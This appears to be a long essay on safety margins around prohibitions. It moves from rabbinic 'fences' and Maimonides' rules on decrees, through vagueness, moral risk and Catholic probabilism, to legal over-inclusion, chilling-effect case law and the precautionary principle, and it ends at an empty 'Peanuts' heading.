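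The second fence belongs to a group of marriage bans called the secondary relations. The rabbis in Hadran's *Yevamot 21* list eight of them, including grandmothers and grandfathers' wives. Rav Ashi compared these bans to guarding an orchard from outside, which protects all of it, while a guard inside protects only what is in front of him. The Talmud's editors called the comparison mistaken because they thought it was too weak. A guard inside at least saves part of the orchard, but in their view a man with no fence would end up with the forbidden relative herself. This seems exaggerated, since most men would never marry a close relative even without a fence. The worry is more reasonable for the wives of half-uncles, because a man could easily be unsure which parent his father and uncle had in common.

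The sages banned reading by an oil lamp on the Sabbath, when biblical law forbids lighting a fire or making it burn longer. *Babylonian Talmud Shabbat 12b* (Schwartz, 2009) explains that an oil lamp flickers when the fuel runs low, and a reader would normally tip it to bring oil to the wick. The ban guards against doing this absent-mindedly. Rabba, a Babylonian rabbi, applied it even to a lamp ten houses high, which no reader could reach.

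Rabbi Ishmael ben Elisha thought that he could read by a lamp on the Sabbath without tilting it. In *The Lamp*, a retelling of the Talmud's story, he was absorbed in his studies and moved his hand towards the lamp, but stopped himself just in time. In Rabbi Nathan's version he did tilt it, and afterwards wrote himself a note promising to bring a sin offering when the Temple was rebuilt. One scholar's lapse doesn't show how often people tilted lamps, but it shows why the sages didn't let readers judge their own self-control. Ishmael had no desire to break the Sabbath. He wanted more light only because he was reading, so the ban on reading by lamplight removes the occasion for the mistake.

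### Rules against too many fences

If every fence could have its own fence, the margins would soon take up most of what the Torah permits. Similarly, if Missouri cut the example bridge's 30-ton limit by another quarter as a buffer, and then cut the new limit by a quarter to protect that one, the posted limit would be less than 17 tons.

The rabbis have a principle against making a decree to protect another decree. They discuss it in Hadran's *Beitzah 3* in connection with an egg laid on a festival. Biblical law forbids picking fruit on a festival. The sages also banned fruit that falls from the tree that day, in case someone who wants more climbs up and picks it. Rav Yosef thought they had banned the egg because it resembles fallen fruit. This seemed to conflict with the principle, because the ban on fallen fruit is itself only a decree. Rav Yosef replied that the sages had banned the fruit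 and the egg together in a single decree.

Rabbi Yitzhak thought that the egg belonged with a different decree, the one against juice that seeps out of fruit, which the sages had banned in case people squeezed out more. Abaye raised the same objection, and Rabbi Yitzhak gave the same answer. Rav Yosef had compared the egg to fruit because both are food, while Rabbi Yitzhak compared it to juice because both start out enclosed in something. If an egg can fit into either decree, a determined court could probably fit most things into an existing decree, which makes the exception convenient. Under the principle, the court must still argue that the new case resembles the old one, which is harder than calling for more caution.

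For the marriage bans, the rabbis openly dropped the principle that one decree should not be made to protect another. Rav Safra invoked it against a further ban, on marrying the wife of the mother's half-brother by the same mother. Rava replied that the bans on secondary relations all worked that way. The sages had extended the biblical ban on the wife of the father's brother by the same father to the wife of the father's brother by the same mother, and from there to the wife of the mother's brother by the same father, because people called all these households "the uncle's".

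Other limits then had to stop the series. For certain relatives, the ban did not extend to earlier or later generations. Another limit was how many marriages linked the two people. The rabbis banned a man from marrying the wife of his mother's half-brother, since the uncle is a blood relative and only one marriage links the man to her. They permitted a wife of his father-in-law who was not his own wife's mother, since two marriages link him to her. The list still grew. The school of Rabbi Hiyya added six relatives to the original eight, and Rav Hillel had seen a written list of sixteen. Ameimar, another rabbi, permitted two women whom Rav Hillel thought were on that list.

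The sages' bans on food made by non-Jews also form a chain. In Posen Library's *The Bread, Oil, and Wine of Non-Jews*, the rabbis explain that their predecessors banned bread and oil because of wine, wine because of the makers' daughters, and the daughters because of "something else", which commentators usually take to mean idolatry. On that reading, the ban on bread is three steps removed from idolatry.

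The oil ban failed, and its failure shows the second limit on fences, which is that a court makes no decree unless most of the community can bear it. In Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Lamed Vav, Part 2*, the rabbis say that Daniel banned the oil in cities and that the disciples of Hillel and Shammai, two leading sages of the first century, extended the ban to the countryside. Rabbi Judah, a grandson of the Mishnah's editor, later lifted it after an inquiry found that most Jews had never observed it. His court relied on the principle about what a community can bear, which was older than the ruling. Brand's *The Eighteen Decrees* notes that the rule on bread softened where people couldn't get bread from a Jewish baker.

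Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher, turned the principle into a procedure in his legal code. *Rabbinic Legislation*, the second chapter of its laws of rebels (Hilkhot Mamrim), requires a court to consider beforehand whether most people can live with a decree. If the court guesses wrong and the practice doesn't spread, the decree is void, and the court may not force people to keep it. Road authorities have no such rule, so a speed limit that most drivers ignore can stay in force for decades. But the test considers only the majority, so it doesn't protect a minority whom a decree burdens much more than everyone else.

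The third limit concerns doubt. Someone who is unsure whether an act breaks a biblical law must treat it as forbidden, but if the law is rabbinic, he may treat the act as permitted. Suppose nobody knows whether a hen laid an egg on the festival or the day before. Rabba thought the ban on eggs laid on a festival was biblical, so on his view nobody may eat this one. Rav Yosef and Rabbi Yitzhak thought the ban was rabbinic, so on their view the doubt should make the egg permitted.

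On the example bridge, which can hold 40 tons but has a 30-ton limit, a driver whose vehicle might weigh either 39 or 41 tons would have to stay off. A driver whose vehicle might weigh either 29 or 31 tons could cross, because the limit already includes a ten-ton margin. Requiring him to stay two tons below the limit in case his scale was wrong would add a second margin. The leniency depends on knowing which kind of law is in doubt, which is one practical reason for the rabbis to keep track of what they added.

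### Adam's fence

Maimonides reconciles rabbinic fences with Deuteronomy's ban on adding to the commandments or taking away from them. He holds that a court may forbid something the Torah permits, but may not present its own ban as biblical law. His example is chicken cooked in milk. The Torah forbids cooking a kid in its mother's milk, and the oral tradition extends this to the meat of all domesticated and wild animals, but not to birds. A court may therefore ban chicken in milk as a safeguard if it says that the Torah permits the dish, but it adds to the Torah if it declares the dish biblically forbidden.

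He also explains that the chicken ban is meant to stop a chain of reasoning before it starts. Without the ban, someone might reason that chicken is allowed because the verse doesn't mention it, and so venison must be allowed too. The next person would allow beef, since the verse mentions only a kid. Another would allow goat meat in cow's milk, and the last would allow it in goat's milk as long as the goat isn't the kid's mother. Each step looks small, as each did at NASA's reviews.

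Other commentators reconciled fences with Deuteronomy differently. According to AlHaTorah's *Safeguarding Torah*, Chizkuni thought the verse concerned only idolatry, the *Kuzari* applied it to laymen but not to judges or prophets, and Nachmanides held that the Torah itself commands people to make safeguards. These readings justify fences without requiring, as Maimonides did, that they be labeled as rabbinic. However, Rheins says in *Re-examining progressive halakhah* that rabbis generally must make clear that their enactments are not additions to the Torah.

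A story in *Avot de-Rabbi Natan*, an ancient companion to Avot, shows what can go wrong when a fence isn't labeled as one. God tells Adam not to eat from the Tree of Knowledge. To keep Eve well away from it, Adam tells her that God said not to eat from it or touch it, or they would die. The snake then touches the tree, shakes it until the fruit falls, and points out that he is still alive. He eats some fruit and survives that too. Eve concludes that everything Adam told her was a lie, and she eats.

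Adam's fence was in the right place, because someone who never touches a tree will not eat from it. His mistake was to attach God's penalty to his own rule. Eve believed that touching the tree would kill her, but she saw the snake touch it unharmed. She had heard both rules from Adam, so when one turned out to be false, she had good reason to doubt the other. If Adam had said, "God told us not to eat from it, and I would rather we didn't touch it either," the snake's shaking the tree would have given her no evidence about the fruit.

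The story ends with two morals. The first is that a person should not add to what he has heard, and the second is Rabbi Yose's remark that a fence ten handbreadths high that stands is better than one of a hundred cubits that falls. The same passage begins by praising Adam, Moses, Job and the prophets for making fences, so its editors can hardly have meant to condemn all fences.

Labelling a fence as a fence has a drawback that is missing from the story, which is that people learn how much room they have. Anyone who reads in the Mishnah that the midnight deadline for the Shema is really dawn knows that he can finish his dinner first, just as a haulier who learns that the bridge with the 30-ton limit can bear 40 may be tempted to load 35. The sages accepted this drawback for the Shema and relied on their own authority to make people keep the earlier deadline.

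### Why accepted fences stay up

Under Maimonides' rules a court can add a fence much more easily than a later court can remove one. He distinguishes three kinds of ruling:

- If a high court derives a law by interpreting the Torah, any later high court may reinterpret the Torah and overturn it.
- If a court issues an ordinary decree and all Israel accepts it, only a court greater in wisdom and in number of supporters may repeal it, even if the reason for the decree has disappeared.
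- If the decree is a fence and all Israel accepts it, no later court may repeal it, however great.

Oddly, a court can therefore change its reading of God's law more freely than it can remove an earlier court's fence around it. Rabbi Yohanan thought that not even the prophet Elijah and his court could lift the eighteen decrees of the disciples of Hillel and Shammai. Maimonides does let a court suspend a fence temporarily, since otherwise the fence would be stricter than the Torah. A court may set aside even the Torah's own commands in an emergency, as a doctor amputates a limb to save a patient. Maimonides also warns a court that has released two decrees not to rush to release a third.

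A good reason to make fences hard to remove is that a court that hears every day how inconvenient a rule is, and seldom sees the sins it prevents, will tend to underrate it, as NASA's managers did with their seals. But if nobody can narrow a margin, nobody can adjust it when they learn more. Under Maimonides' rule, a fence stays in force even when everyone agrees that the danger has gone, so if each generation adds a few, the total can only rise. The community's main chance to refuse a fence is at the start, by not taking up the practice.

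No high court of this kind has sat since antiquity, so nobody can now impose a fence on all Jews or formally lift one. Instead, strictness grows by custom. A family or community adopts a practice stricter than the law requires, and after some generations its descendants may regard themselves as bound by it. Banks' private margins above the official buffers grow in a similar way, without any regulator asking for them.

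### Whether people press against the fence

People certainly look for leniency in rabbinic prohibitions, and Jewish law makes this easier by resolving doubts about them leniently. The best-known case is the eruv. Biblical law forbids carrying things on the Sabbath between a private space, such as a house, and a public one. The sages extended the ban to many shared or open areas that are not fully public, such as courtyards and most residential streets. But they allowed residents to carry things within such an area if they enclose it, often with little more than poles and wire, and share some food to make it a joint household. This allows parents to push a pram to the synagogue.

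The community goes right up to the rabbinic limit on carrying and deliberately moves that limit with a legal device, the eruv. If a storm brings down the eruv wire and a mother carries her baby home on the Sabbath without knowing the wire is down, she breaks a rabbinic rule but not a biblical one. This protection depends on the street not being a public space in the biblical sense. Authorities disagree about how busy a street must be to count as one, and where it does count, poles and wire are not enough to permit carrying.

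So the pressure moves to the fence, and most of the slips happen there too. It is harder to say whether fewer people break biblical law as a result. Nobody seems to have compared how often people tilt lamps or miss prayers with and without the decrees, and people who keep the fences are probably more careful anyway. The fences at least make sense for someone who forgets or falls asleep. They do much less for someone who no longer cares, because he can break both the decree and the commandment in the same evening.

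### Growing stringency

Critics of modern strictness worry about Adam's problem on a larger scale. In The Jerusalem Post's *Tradition Today*, a former president of the International Rabbinical Assembly accepts that many fences are good and necessary, but complains that people now add them without regard for the consequences. He wonders what a "mehadrin" certificate, a label for extra-strict kosher food, can mean on fruit or water. His more serious example is conversion. He describes rabbinical courts that deny a woman the chance to become Jewish because she can't recite a certain prayer by heart, or won't promise never to swim in a pool with men, although Jewish law requires neither.

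The historian Haym Soloveitchik offered an explanation for the trend in his 1994 essay *Rupture and Reconstruction*. Orthodox Jews in Europe had learned how to keep the law mainly by watching their parents and neighbours. Migration and the Holocaust destroyed many of those communities, and the next generations turned to books. Books set out several opinions where a family had followed one practice, and a conscientious reader tends to satisfy the strictest opinion to be sure of keeping the law. Soloveitchik was describing this change more than attacking it, but on his account people can become stricter without anybody deciding that the old practice was unsafe.

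Some rabbis have tried to remove one fence, the ban on legumes at Passover. Biblical law forbids leavened food made from five kinds of grain. Since the Middle Ages, Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, have also avoided rice, beans and lentils. The usual explanations are that people might confuse these with grain, or that some grain might get mixed in with them. Most Sephardi Jews, whose ancestors came from Spain, never adopted the ban. In 2015 the law committee of the Conservative movement in the United States approved two opinions that allow Ashkenazim to eat these foods. David Golinkin, who wrote one of them, had argued since the 1980s that the custom raises food prices, divides Jews from one another and leads people to scoff at the commandments in general.

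Orthodox authorities still regard the custom as binding on Ashkenazim. Maimonides' ban on repealing fences doesn't settle the question, because it applies to fences that all Israel accepted, and this custom was never accepted that widely.

Golinkin's last point resembles an argument on the other side. Rheins describes the argument that people who stop respecting one rabbinic enactment will eventually lose respect for all of them, so reinforcing any one protects the rest. If that is true, a court should be slow to abandon a fence and just as slow to build one that people will find silly, since their contempt for it would spread to the others.

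Defenders value fences for more than the sins they prevent. Schwartz thinks that the sages had a vision of what the Sabbath should feel like, and that their rules needed authority in all circumstances to create it. This view better explains Rabba's ban on reading by a lamp ten houses high, which prevents no tilting. Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century commentator, pointed out that a merchant could avoid every kind of work that the Torah forbids on the Sabbath and still spend the day weighing produce, shifting barrels and doing business in the market. He thought the Torah required more of people than avoiding what it prohibits. Habits also make a rule easier to keep, because someone who has never done business on a Saturday doesn't have to decide each week whether a particular errand is allowed.

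On this defence, it hardly matters whether people go right up to the fence, because the fence is valued for the life inside it. A quiet Friday evening may be worth having even in a house where nobody would ever have touched the lamp. That is a good reason for people to keep fences they have chosen or grown up with, but it does little for the woman the court turned away, who bears the extra strictness without getting the Sabbath it is supposed to protect.

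## Vague prohibitions and how far to stay from them

The rabbis could set a deadline some hours before dawn because everyone knows when dawn comes. Many moral and legal prohibitions have no such definite point to measure from. Managers must not coerce their staff and drivers must take reasonable care, but nobody can say exactly where coercion or carelessness begins. People can still keep their distance from both, but it is harder to say how much distance is enough, or whether there is a line at all.

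### One dollar at a time

Suppose a manager asks an employee to lend him her holiday cottage and hints that her bonus depends on it. If she stands to lose $1, the hint is rude but it doesn't coerce her. If she stands to lose $20,000, it does. Yet an argument in small steps seems to show that the larger threat is as harmless as the smaller one:

1. A threat to withhold $1 does not coerce her.
2. If a threat to withhold some amount does not coerce her, a threat to withhold one dollar more does not coerce her either.
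3. So, after 19,999 steps, a threat to withhold $20,000 does not coerce her.

Raising a threat from $812 to $813 does not seem enough to make it coercive, but the argument's conclusion is absurd. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, it needs a series in which neighbouring cases differ only slightly, and a description that is true of the first case and false of the last. The description must also seem tolerant, meaning that slight differences never seem to change whether it applies. The amounts in the middle are borderline cases. Someone who knows everything about the employee's finances and the manager's tone may still not know whether to call the request coercive.

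Philosophers usually use graver examples. Wen starts from the common intuition that it is permissible to kill one person to save a billion people but not to save five, which leaves many numbers in between unclear. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, imagines a zygote that grows in an incubator into a child who can survive alone. At some stage we would give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it seems odd that it should gain this status in a particular millisecond.

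### Whether there is a line at all

Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) defends epistemicism, the view that step 2 is false because there is an exact amount, perhaps $813, at which the manager's hint becomes coercive. The way people use the word "coercive" fixes that amount, but the relationship is too complicated for anyone to work out. Hawthorne's *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) defends the same approach to moral vagueness against several recent objections.

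Many other philosophers think no such amount exists. Some of them say this is because people have never settled exactly what the word "coercive" means. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that this explanation is not open to moral realists, who think moral facts don't depend on what people say or believe. If two communities drew the line around "wrong" in slightly different places, a realist would say they disagreed about one question, not that each was right about its own word. So loose usage can't be the source of the vagueness, and a realist who accepts moral vagueness has to locate it in the moral facts themselves.

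For an epistemicist, the manager is in much the same position as the engineers whose reactor cracked at an unknown output, and a margin protects him in the same way. Williamson adds that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose the line is at $813, but the manager would make the same judgments if it were as low as $613. He may correctly believe that a $700 threat isn't coercive, but he is right partly by luck, so he doesn't know it. He can know this only about threats below about $613, so if he makes only threats he knows aren't coercive, he will stay at least $200 or so below the line.

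If there is no line, the manager can't be unlucky about where it lies. Between $300 and $3,000, say, there may be no answer to whether he coerces her. He could still make only requests that are innocent on every reasonable way of drawing the line, which would be a robust constraint like those in mathematical optimization. But he might instead think it is enough that an act isn't definitely wrong. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* compares three kinds of theory about how to decide when it is indeterminate what one ought to do, so a margin around a range of cases that have no answer needs a further argument.

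In practice the two views lead to similar margins. On both, a $2,900 threat is worse than a $310 one, either because it is more likely to be over the line or because it is over the line on more ways of drawing it. On either view, research is unlikely to narrow the margin much, whereas tests could narrow the reactor's. Silk (2019), in *Theories of vagueness and theories of law*, denies that the correct theory of vagueness has the implications for law that people often claim. That seems right at least for margins, so a legislator can set one without deciding which view is correct.

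### The argument for caution

If the manager can't tell whether a hint would be coercive, he can choose not to give it. The general argument is that one should abstain when an act may be gravely wrong and abstaining is certainly permitted.

In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) argues roughly that someone who knows she doesn't know whether a creature has significant moral status is to blame if she kills it, unless she thinks something of great moral importance compels her to. He suggests that this argument counts against killing and eating certain animals. Dan Moller argues similarly in *Abortion and Moral Risk* (2011) that even someone who finds the arguments for abortion convincing should admit that clever people often get hard moral questions wrong, and that this gives her some reason against having an abortion. He treats the risk as one reason among others, whose weight depends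 on how likely and how serious the wrong would be and on what the woman would have to give up.

In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), Brian Weatherson objects that the argument treats moral ignorance like factual ignorance. A demolition crew that doesn't know whether anyone is inside a building must not blow it up, because the crew should care about whoever might be there. But a person may know every relevant fact about an animal and be unsure only whether killing it is wrong. If she refrains for that reason alone, Weatherson thinks she is concerned with avoiding wrongdoing as such, whereas a good person cares about things like pain and freedom.

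This objection is strongest when all the facts are known, which is rare. The manager usually doesn't know how badly his employee needs the bonus, which is an ordinary factual uncertainty. Even if he knew, he could care about her freedom and be unsure how much it requires of him, and that doesn't look like an unhealthy interest in his own moral record. Still, Weatherson has a point against people who give up something valuable merely because some philosopher might be right.

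The requirement that abstaining be certainly permitted is harder to meet, and it fails in the standard examples of moral vagueness. Someone who declines to kill one person to save 10,000 lets 10,000 people die, and Dougherty's choice between ending the life of the cat and that of the growing human leaves no way to abstain. Even the manager may have a duty to ask. If he runs a hospital ward and never presses anyone to work on a Sunday, patients go without nurses. The argument for caution is good when the request is for a cottage, but on the ward he has to weigh two possible wrongs. Precaution can itself cause harm, so calling one option safe often settles the question before that harm has been considered.

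### Probable opinions and the safer course

Catholic theologians argued over the same problem for centuries, because confessors had to tell people what to do when the authorities disagreed about whether an act was sinful. Theologians called an opinion "probable" if good reasons or respected authors supported it, so two opposite opinions could both be probable.

| Position | When one may act on the more permissive opinion |
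|---|---|
| Tutiorism | Only if it is certain or almost certain |
| Probabiliorism | If it is more probable than the stricter one |
| Equiprobabilism | If the two are about equally probable |
| Probabilism | If it is solidly probable, even if the stricter one is more so |
| Laxism | If it has even slight support |

The Dominican Bartolomé de Medina stated probabilism in 1577, and many Jesuits took it up. Their main argument was that a doubtful law does not bind, since a person can't be obliged to obey a law that nobody has made clear. Critics answered that someone who really wants to avoid sin won't take the risk. Blaise Pascal mocked the probabilists in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) for permitting almost anything that one serious author had approved. Under that rule, the effective line moves to wherever the most lenient respected author puts it, and people who want permission will look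 for him. Popes eventually condemned both extremes, laxism in 1679 and strict tutiorism in 1690.

The probabilists were lenient about doubts over what the law required, but they made an exception for doubts over facts when somebody else might be hurt, which answers some of the criticism. A hunter who sees something move in the bushes may not shoot on the probable opinion that it is a deer, and a doctor may not choose a doubtful remedy over a safe one. Jewish law is also stricter about some doubts than others, but the difference depends on whether the law in question is biblical or rabbinic.

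### The vague edge of a buffer

A manager who resolves to stay well away from coercion has adopted another vague rule. If the borderline cases begin around $300, saying exactly where they begin is no easier than saying where coercion begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It seems to threaten the idea of a buffer, because if an unclear edge is a reason to keep away, then the buffer's own unclear edge is a reason to add a second buffer, and so on until the manager may not ask his staff for anything.

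The regress stops because less is at stake at each step outwards. A manager who isn't sure whether a $290 threat falls inside his buffer can still be sure that it is far from a $20,000 one. If he wrongly decides that it is outside and makes it, he has made a borderline request at worst. It is worth accepting some inconvenience to avoid clear coercion, but much less to avoid cases that might be borderline.

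He can also set a numerical limit, such as never attaching a consequence above $50 to a favour. That rule is precise, even though nothing important changes between $50 and $51. Anyone can set such a limit within the clearly harmless area, even though nobody can decree where coercion begins. This approach fails only if no area is clearly harmless, or if the harmless actions it rules out are too valuable to give up.

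### Clear rules that forbid too much

Legislators do the same thing on a larger scale. US federal employees, for example, generally may not give their boss a present worth more than $10. Most presents over $10 are harmless, but the rule forbids them along with the few that employees give because they are afraid not to. Lawyers call this over-inclusion. The government accepts it because officials can check a price much more easily than they can tell whether an employee felt pressured.

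Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), treat the precision of a law as a trade-off. A precise rule is expensive to draft and will forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones, but people can follow it without a lawyer and courts can apply it cheaply. It therefore makes most sense when the same kind of conduct comes up often and the cases are similar.

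Suppose managers at a large company make 1,000 personal requests to their staff in a year, of which 20 are coercive. A ban on coercive requests stops only five of the 20, because managers judge their own requests generously. A ban on all requests for money or property is clearer and stops 15, but it also stops 300 harmless requests. Since it prevents ten more coercive requests than the first ban, it is better only if a coercive request is more than 30 times as bad as the loss of a harmless one. That is plausible when managers ask for loans or the use of a cottage. It would be less plausible if the ban also stopped employees from collecting money for a sick colleague.

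Exceptions for harmless cases can remove the over-inclusion, but they make a rule less predictable if someone has to judge which cases are harmless. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer discusses a restaurant that bans dogs because they often annoy customers. The ban also excludes a quiet guide dog, and it doesn't cover other animals that would annoy customers, such as bears. But if the doorman admits every dog he thinks won't annoy anyone, the restaurant is back to banning annoyance, and customers again can't tell in advance whether he will let their dog in. A listed exception for guide dogs avoids this problem because the doorman doesn't have to judge the dog's temperament. Schauer argues that any real rule must produce bad results in some cases, so people who want its benefits have to accept them.

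When a rule is clear, people know exactly how far they may go, which encourages them to go that far. Justice Holmes thought they were entitled to. Each person chooses their own safety margin under a vague standard.

### How wide a margin people choose for themselves

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, work out how wide that private margin will be for someone who cares only about his average profit and must act before he knows where a court will draw the line. He may hold back too much or too little, even if the court is right on average.

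Suppose the law makes hauliers liable for "unreasonably heavy" loads. Each ton above 20 does $10 of damage to the road. An extra ton earns the haulier $20 when he already has 20 tons aboard, $10 when he has 30 and nothing when he has 40. The best load for society is 30 tons, because each ton beyond that does more damage than it earns. Courts aim for 30 but err equally often in both directions, with a standard deviation of 4 tons. If a court finds a load too heavy, the haulier pays for all the damage it has done.

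At 30 tons, he has two things to consider before adding another:

- The extra ton earns him $10 and does $10 of damage, but he pays for damage only half the time. On average he gains $5.
- It also raises his chance of losing in court by about ten percentage points, and if he loses he owes $100 for the whole load. On average this costs him $10.

He is $5 worse off with the extra ton, so he will carry less than 30. In general, the gain from going one unit beyond the socially best level is

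**(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L**

Here *F* is the chance that the court finds against him, and *F′* is how much that chance rises with one more unit. *L* is the total damage, and *L′* is the damage from one more unit. He holds back too much if the result is negative and goes too far if it is positive.

The size of the uncertainty matters because it changes *F′*. With a standard deviation of 12 tons, another ton raises his chance of losing by only about three percentage points. That costs him $3.30 on average, less than the $5 he gains, so he will carry more than 30 tons.

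| Standard deviation of the court's line | Load if he pays for all the damage | Load if he pays only for damage above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tons | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 tons | 28.1 | 31.8 |
| 4 tons | 28.5 | 32.6 |
| 8 tons | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| 12 tons | 31.0 | 33.8 |

When a haulier pays for all the damage, a little vagueness makes him keep a margin of nearly two tons, though no law requires one. As the vagueness increases, the margin shrinks and then disappears, because he can't do much to affect the verdict and so has little reason to try.

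The last column assumes that he pays only for the damage above the line the court draws. A slight violation then costs him almost nothing, so he has no reason to leave a margin, and uncertainty about the line makes him bolder because he will sometimes escape liability. The margin people leave therefore depends heavily on whether a careless person also pays for harm that care would not have prevented.

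One of the two remedies Calfee and Craswell consider is for courts to change the penalty. Doubling the payments in the last column would bring the haulier back to 30 tons, because in that column he pays only half the time. If he pays for all the damage and the standard deviation is 4 tons, the penalty should instead fall by about a third. This reduction contradicts the traditional advice to raise penalties whenever offenders might escape them.

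Courts can also move the line they aim for. If they aimed for 27 tons instead of 30, again with a standard deviation of 4, the haulier would cut his load by about 1.2 tons in either column. Calfee and Craswell show that behaviour normally moves in the same direction as the line but by less, much as drivers slow down by less than the speed limit drops. But they warn that very little is known about how changing the official standard affects courts' decisions.

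The model also leaves out differences in temperament. Faced with the full damages, somebody who dislikes risk holds back more than the haulier does. A vague law therefore tends to restrict timid people most, and they are probably not the people the legislator was worried about.

Bold people may learn that they can go past the legal limit before anyone is likely to enforce it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) gives the example of securities regulators who are more likely to pursue a company that overstated its earnings by 30% than one that did so by 10%, even if they think both broke the law. Companies can also pay for advice about how far they can go. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and that a regulator can counter this by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is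 still ambiguous.

### Veterans, teachers and a truck in a tunnel

American courts have sometimes treated the extra distance a person keeps from a prohibition as an injury to that person, and sometimes as his own responsibility. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California required veterans seeking a property-tax exemption to swear that they did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The veterans in the case crossed out the oath, and the assessors refused them the exemption. Even a veteran who signed could have to prove that he didn't engage in such advocacy if the assessor doubted him.

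The Court assumed that California could withhold the exemption from people whose speech was criminal, but it objected to making applicants prove that their speech was lawful. Courts sometimes get facts wrong, so a man who bears that burden "must steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than he would if the state had to prove his speech unlawful. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, the burden raises his chance of losing, whatever he says. The Court noted that general standards make the problem worse, but its remedy was to make the state prove its case.

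Six years later, the Court applied the idea to vague wording in *Baggett v. Bullitt*, striking down two oaths for Washington state employees as unduly vague. LexPlug's *Baggett v. Bullitt* explains that one oath might have applied to a professor who taught a student he knew to be a Communist. The other required teachers to promote respect for the country's institutions, which might have ruled out criticizing them. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech for fear of punishment.

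The U.S. Supreme Court was much less sympathetic to a trucking company in *Boyce Motor Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1952). Federal rules told drivers carrying explosives or flammable goods to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". Prosecutors accused the company of sending carbon bisulphide, a highly flammable chemical, through the Holland Tunnel three times. The company argued that the rule was too vague to enforce. The Court disagreed, reasoning that someone who deliberately goes "perilously close" to forbidden conduct can fairly be made to take the risk of crossing the line.

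The truck rule's phrase "so far as practicable" is about as vague as anything in the oaths, so clarity doesn't explain the difference. One reason for the difference is that the government had to prove that a safer and commercially practicable route existed, and that the company either knew of it or had deliberately avoided finding out. A company that honestly thought the tunnel was its only practicable route was not guilty. The knowledge requirement protects people who come near the line by accident, so they don't need a wide margin. The veterans had no such protection, because they had to prove their own innocence.

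The loss from staying away also differs. A detour takes time and fuel, and the company can pass some of that on to its customers. The cargo's danger to others is plain. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey's *May 13, 1949* describes how a fire started in the Holland Tunnel when a drum of the same chemical fell off a truck. Speech near the line may be valuable, and most of its value usually goes to people other than the speaker. Suppose an article earns its writer $200 and there is a 3% chance that a court will take $10,000 from him for it. His expected penalty is $300, more than he would earn, so he doesn't publish, although the article is almost certainly lawful and might have been worth a great deal to its readers. Schauer argued in a 1978 article on the chilling effect that courts are bound to make some mistakes, and that the law should prefer letting harmful speech go unpunished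 to punishing lawful speech.

A driver with a dangerous load also knows that the road around the tunnel is safer than the road through it, even if he may not know exactly when a detour stops being practicable. The teachers in Washington couldn't tell what they had to avoid. To be safe, a teacher might have had to stop teaching a student, stop using a textbook or give up an opinion, and she couldn't know when she had done enough.

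## Precautionary bans and the risks they create

A ban that keeps people away from one danger can lead them into another. The truck driver at the Holland Tunnel had a safe detour, and officials who restrict a food, a drug or a source of energy often assume that there is a safe alternative too. A safety margin ordinarily reduces output, but a precautionary ban can also cause deaths, and it then does more harm the more closely people obey it.

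### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about what to do when something may be dangerous and the evidence is incomplete. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) describes the weak form as the claim that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate. Hardly anyone disagrees, since people insure their houses without proof that there will be a fire. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* mentions the complaint that weak versions are trivial for this reason.

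The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects that this form "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor. The strong form rules out the reactor because it might melt down, and a coal plant because it would pollute the air. It also rules out doing without the electricity, because that would leave some old people in cold homes. People who think the principle gives a clear answer here have probably considered only one of the three risks.

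*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a shift in the burden of proof that makes firms research the risks of what they do. Drug companies already work under a similar rule, and it doesn't paralyse medicine because it applies to the seller of a new drug and leaves existing treatments alone. But Sunstein's underlying point still holds. If a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year and extra tests delay it by two years, 2,000 people die waiting for it. Someone still has to judge whether those tests prevent more deaths than that.

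### Four kinds of side effect

Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) collects cases in which campaigns against one risk created others. It classifies the new risks by whether the harm is of the same type as the original and whether it falls on the same people.

| Name | Type of harm | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same people | Farmers replace a banned pesticide with another that is just as likely to cause cancer in the people who eat the crop |
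| Risk substitution | Different | Same people | Clozapine relieves schizophrenia but can destroy the patient's white blood cells |
| Risk transfer | Same | Other people | A taller chimney clears the air around a factory and sends the smoke to towns downwind |
| Risk transformation | Different | Other people | Farmers replace DDT, which builds up in wildlife, with chemicals that poison farm workers |

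Officials are more likely to overlook a new risk when it falls on other people, especially if those people are another agency's responsibility. A patient on clozapine can weigh both risks herself, and her doctor can test her blood, but farm workers had no say in the ban on DDT.

Some environmentalists distrust this way of thinking. Esty recounts in *What's the Risk in Risk?* that the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency took risk off the agency's list of guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of environmental leaders. They thought that centring the agency's work on risk analysis hindered regulation. The worry is reasonable, because a company that wants to delay a rule can always name a possible side effect and ask for another study. The best protection against this is to demand the same quality of evidence for the side effect as for the original danger.

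### Peanuts

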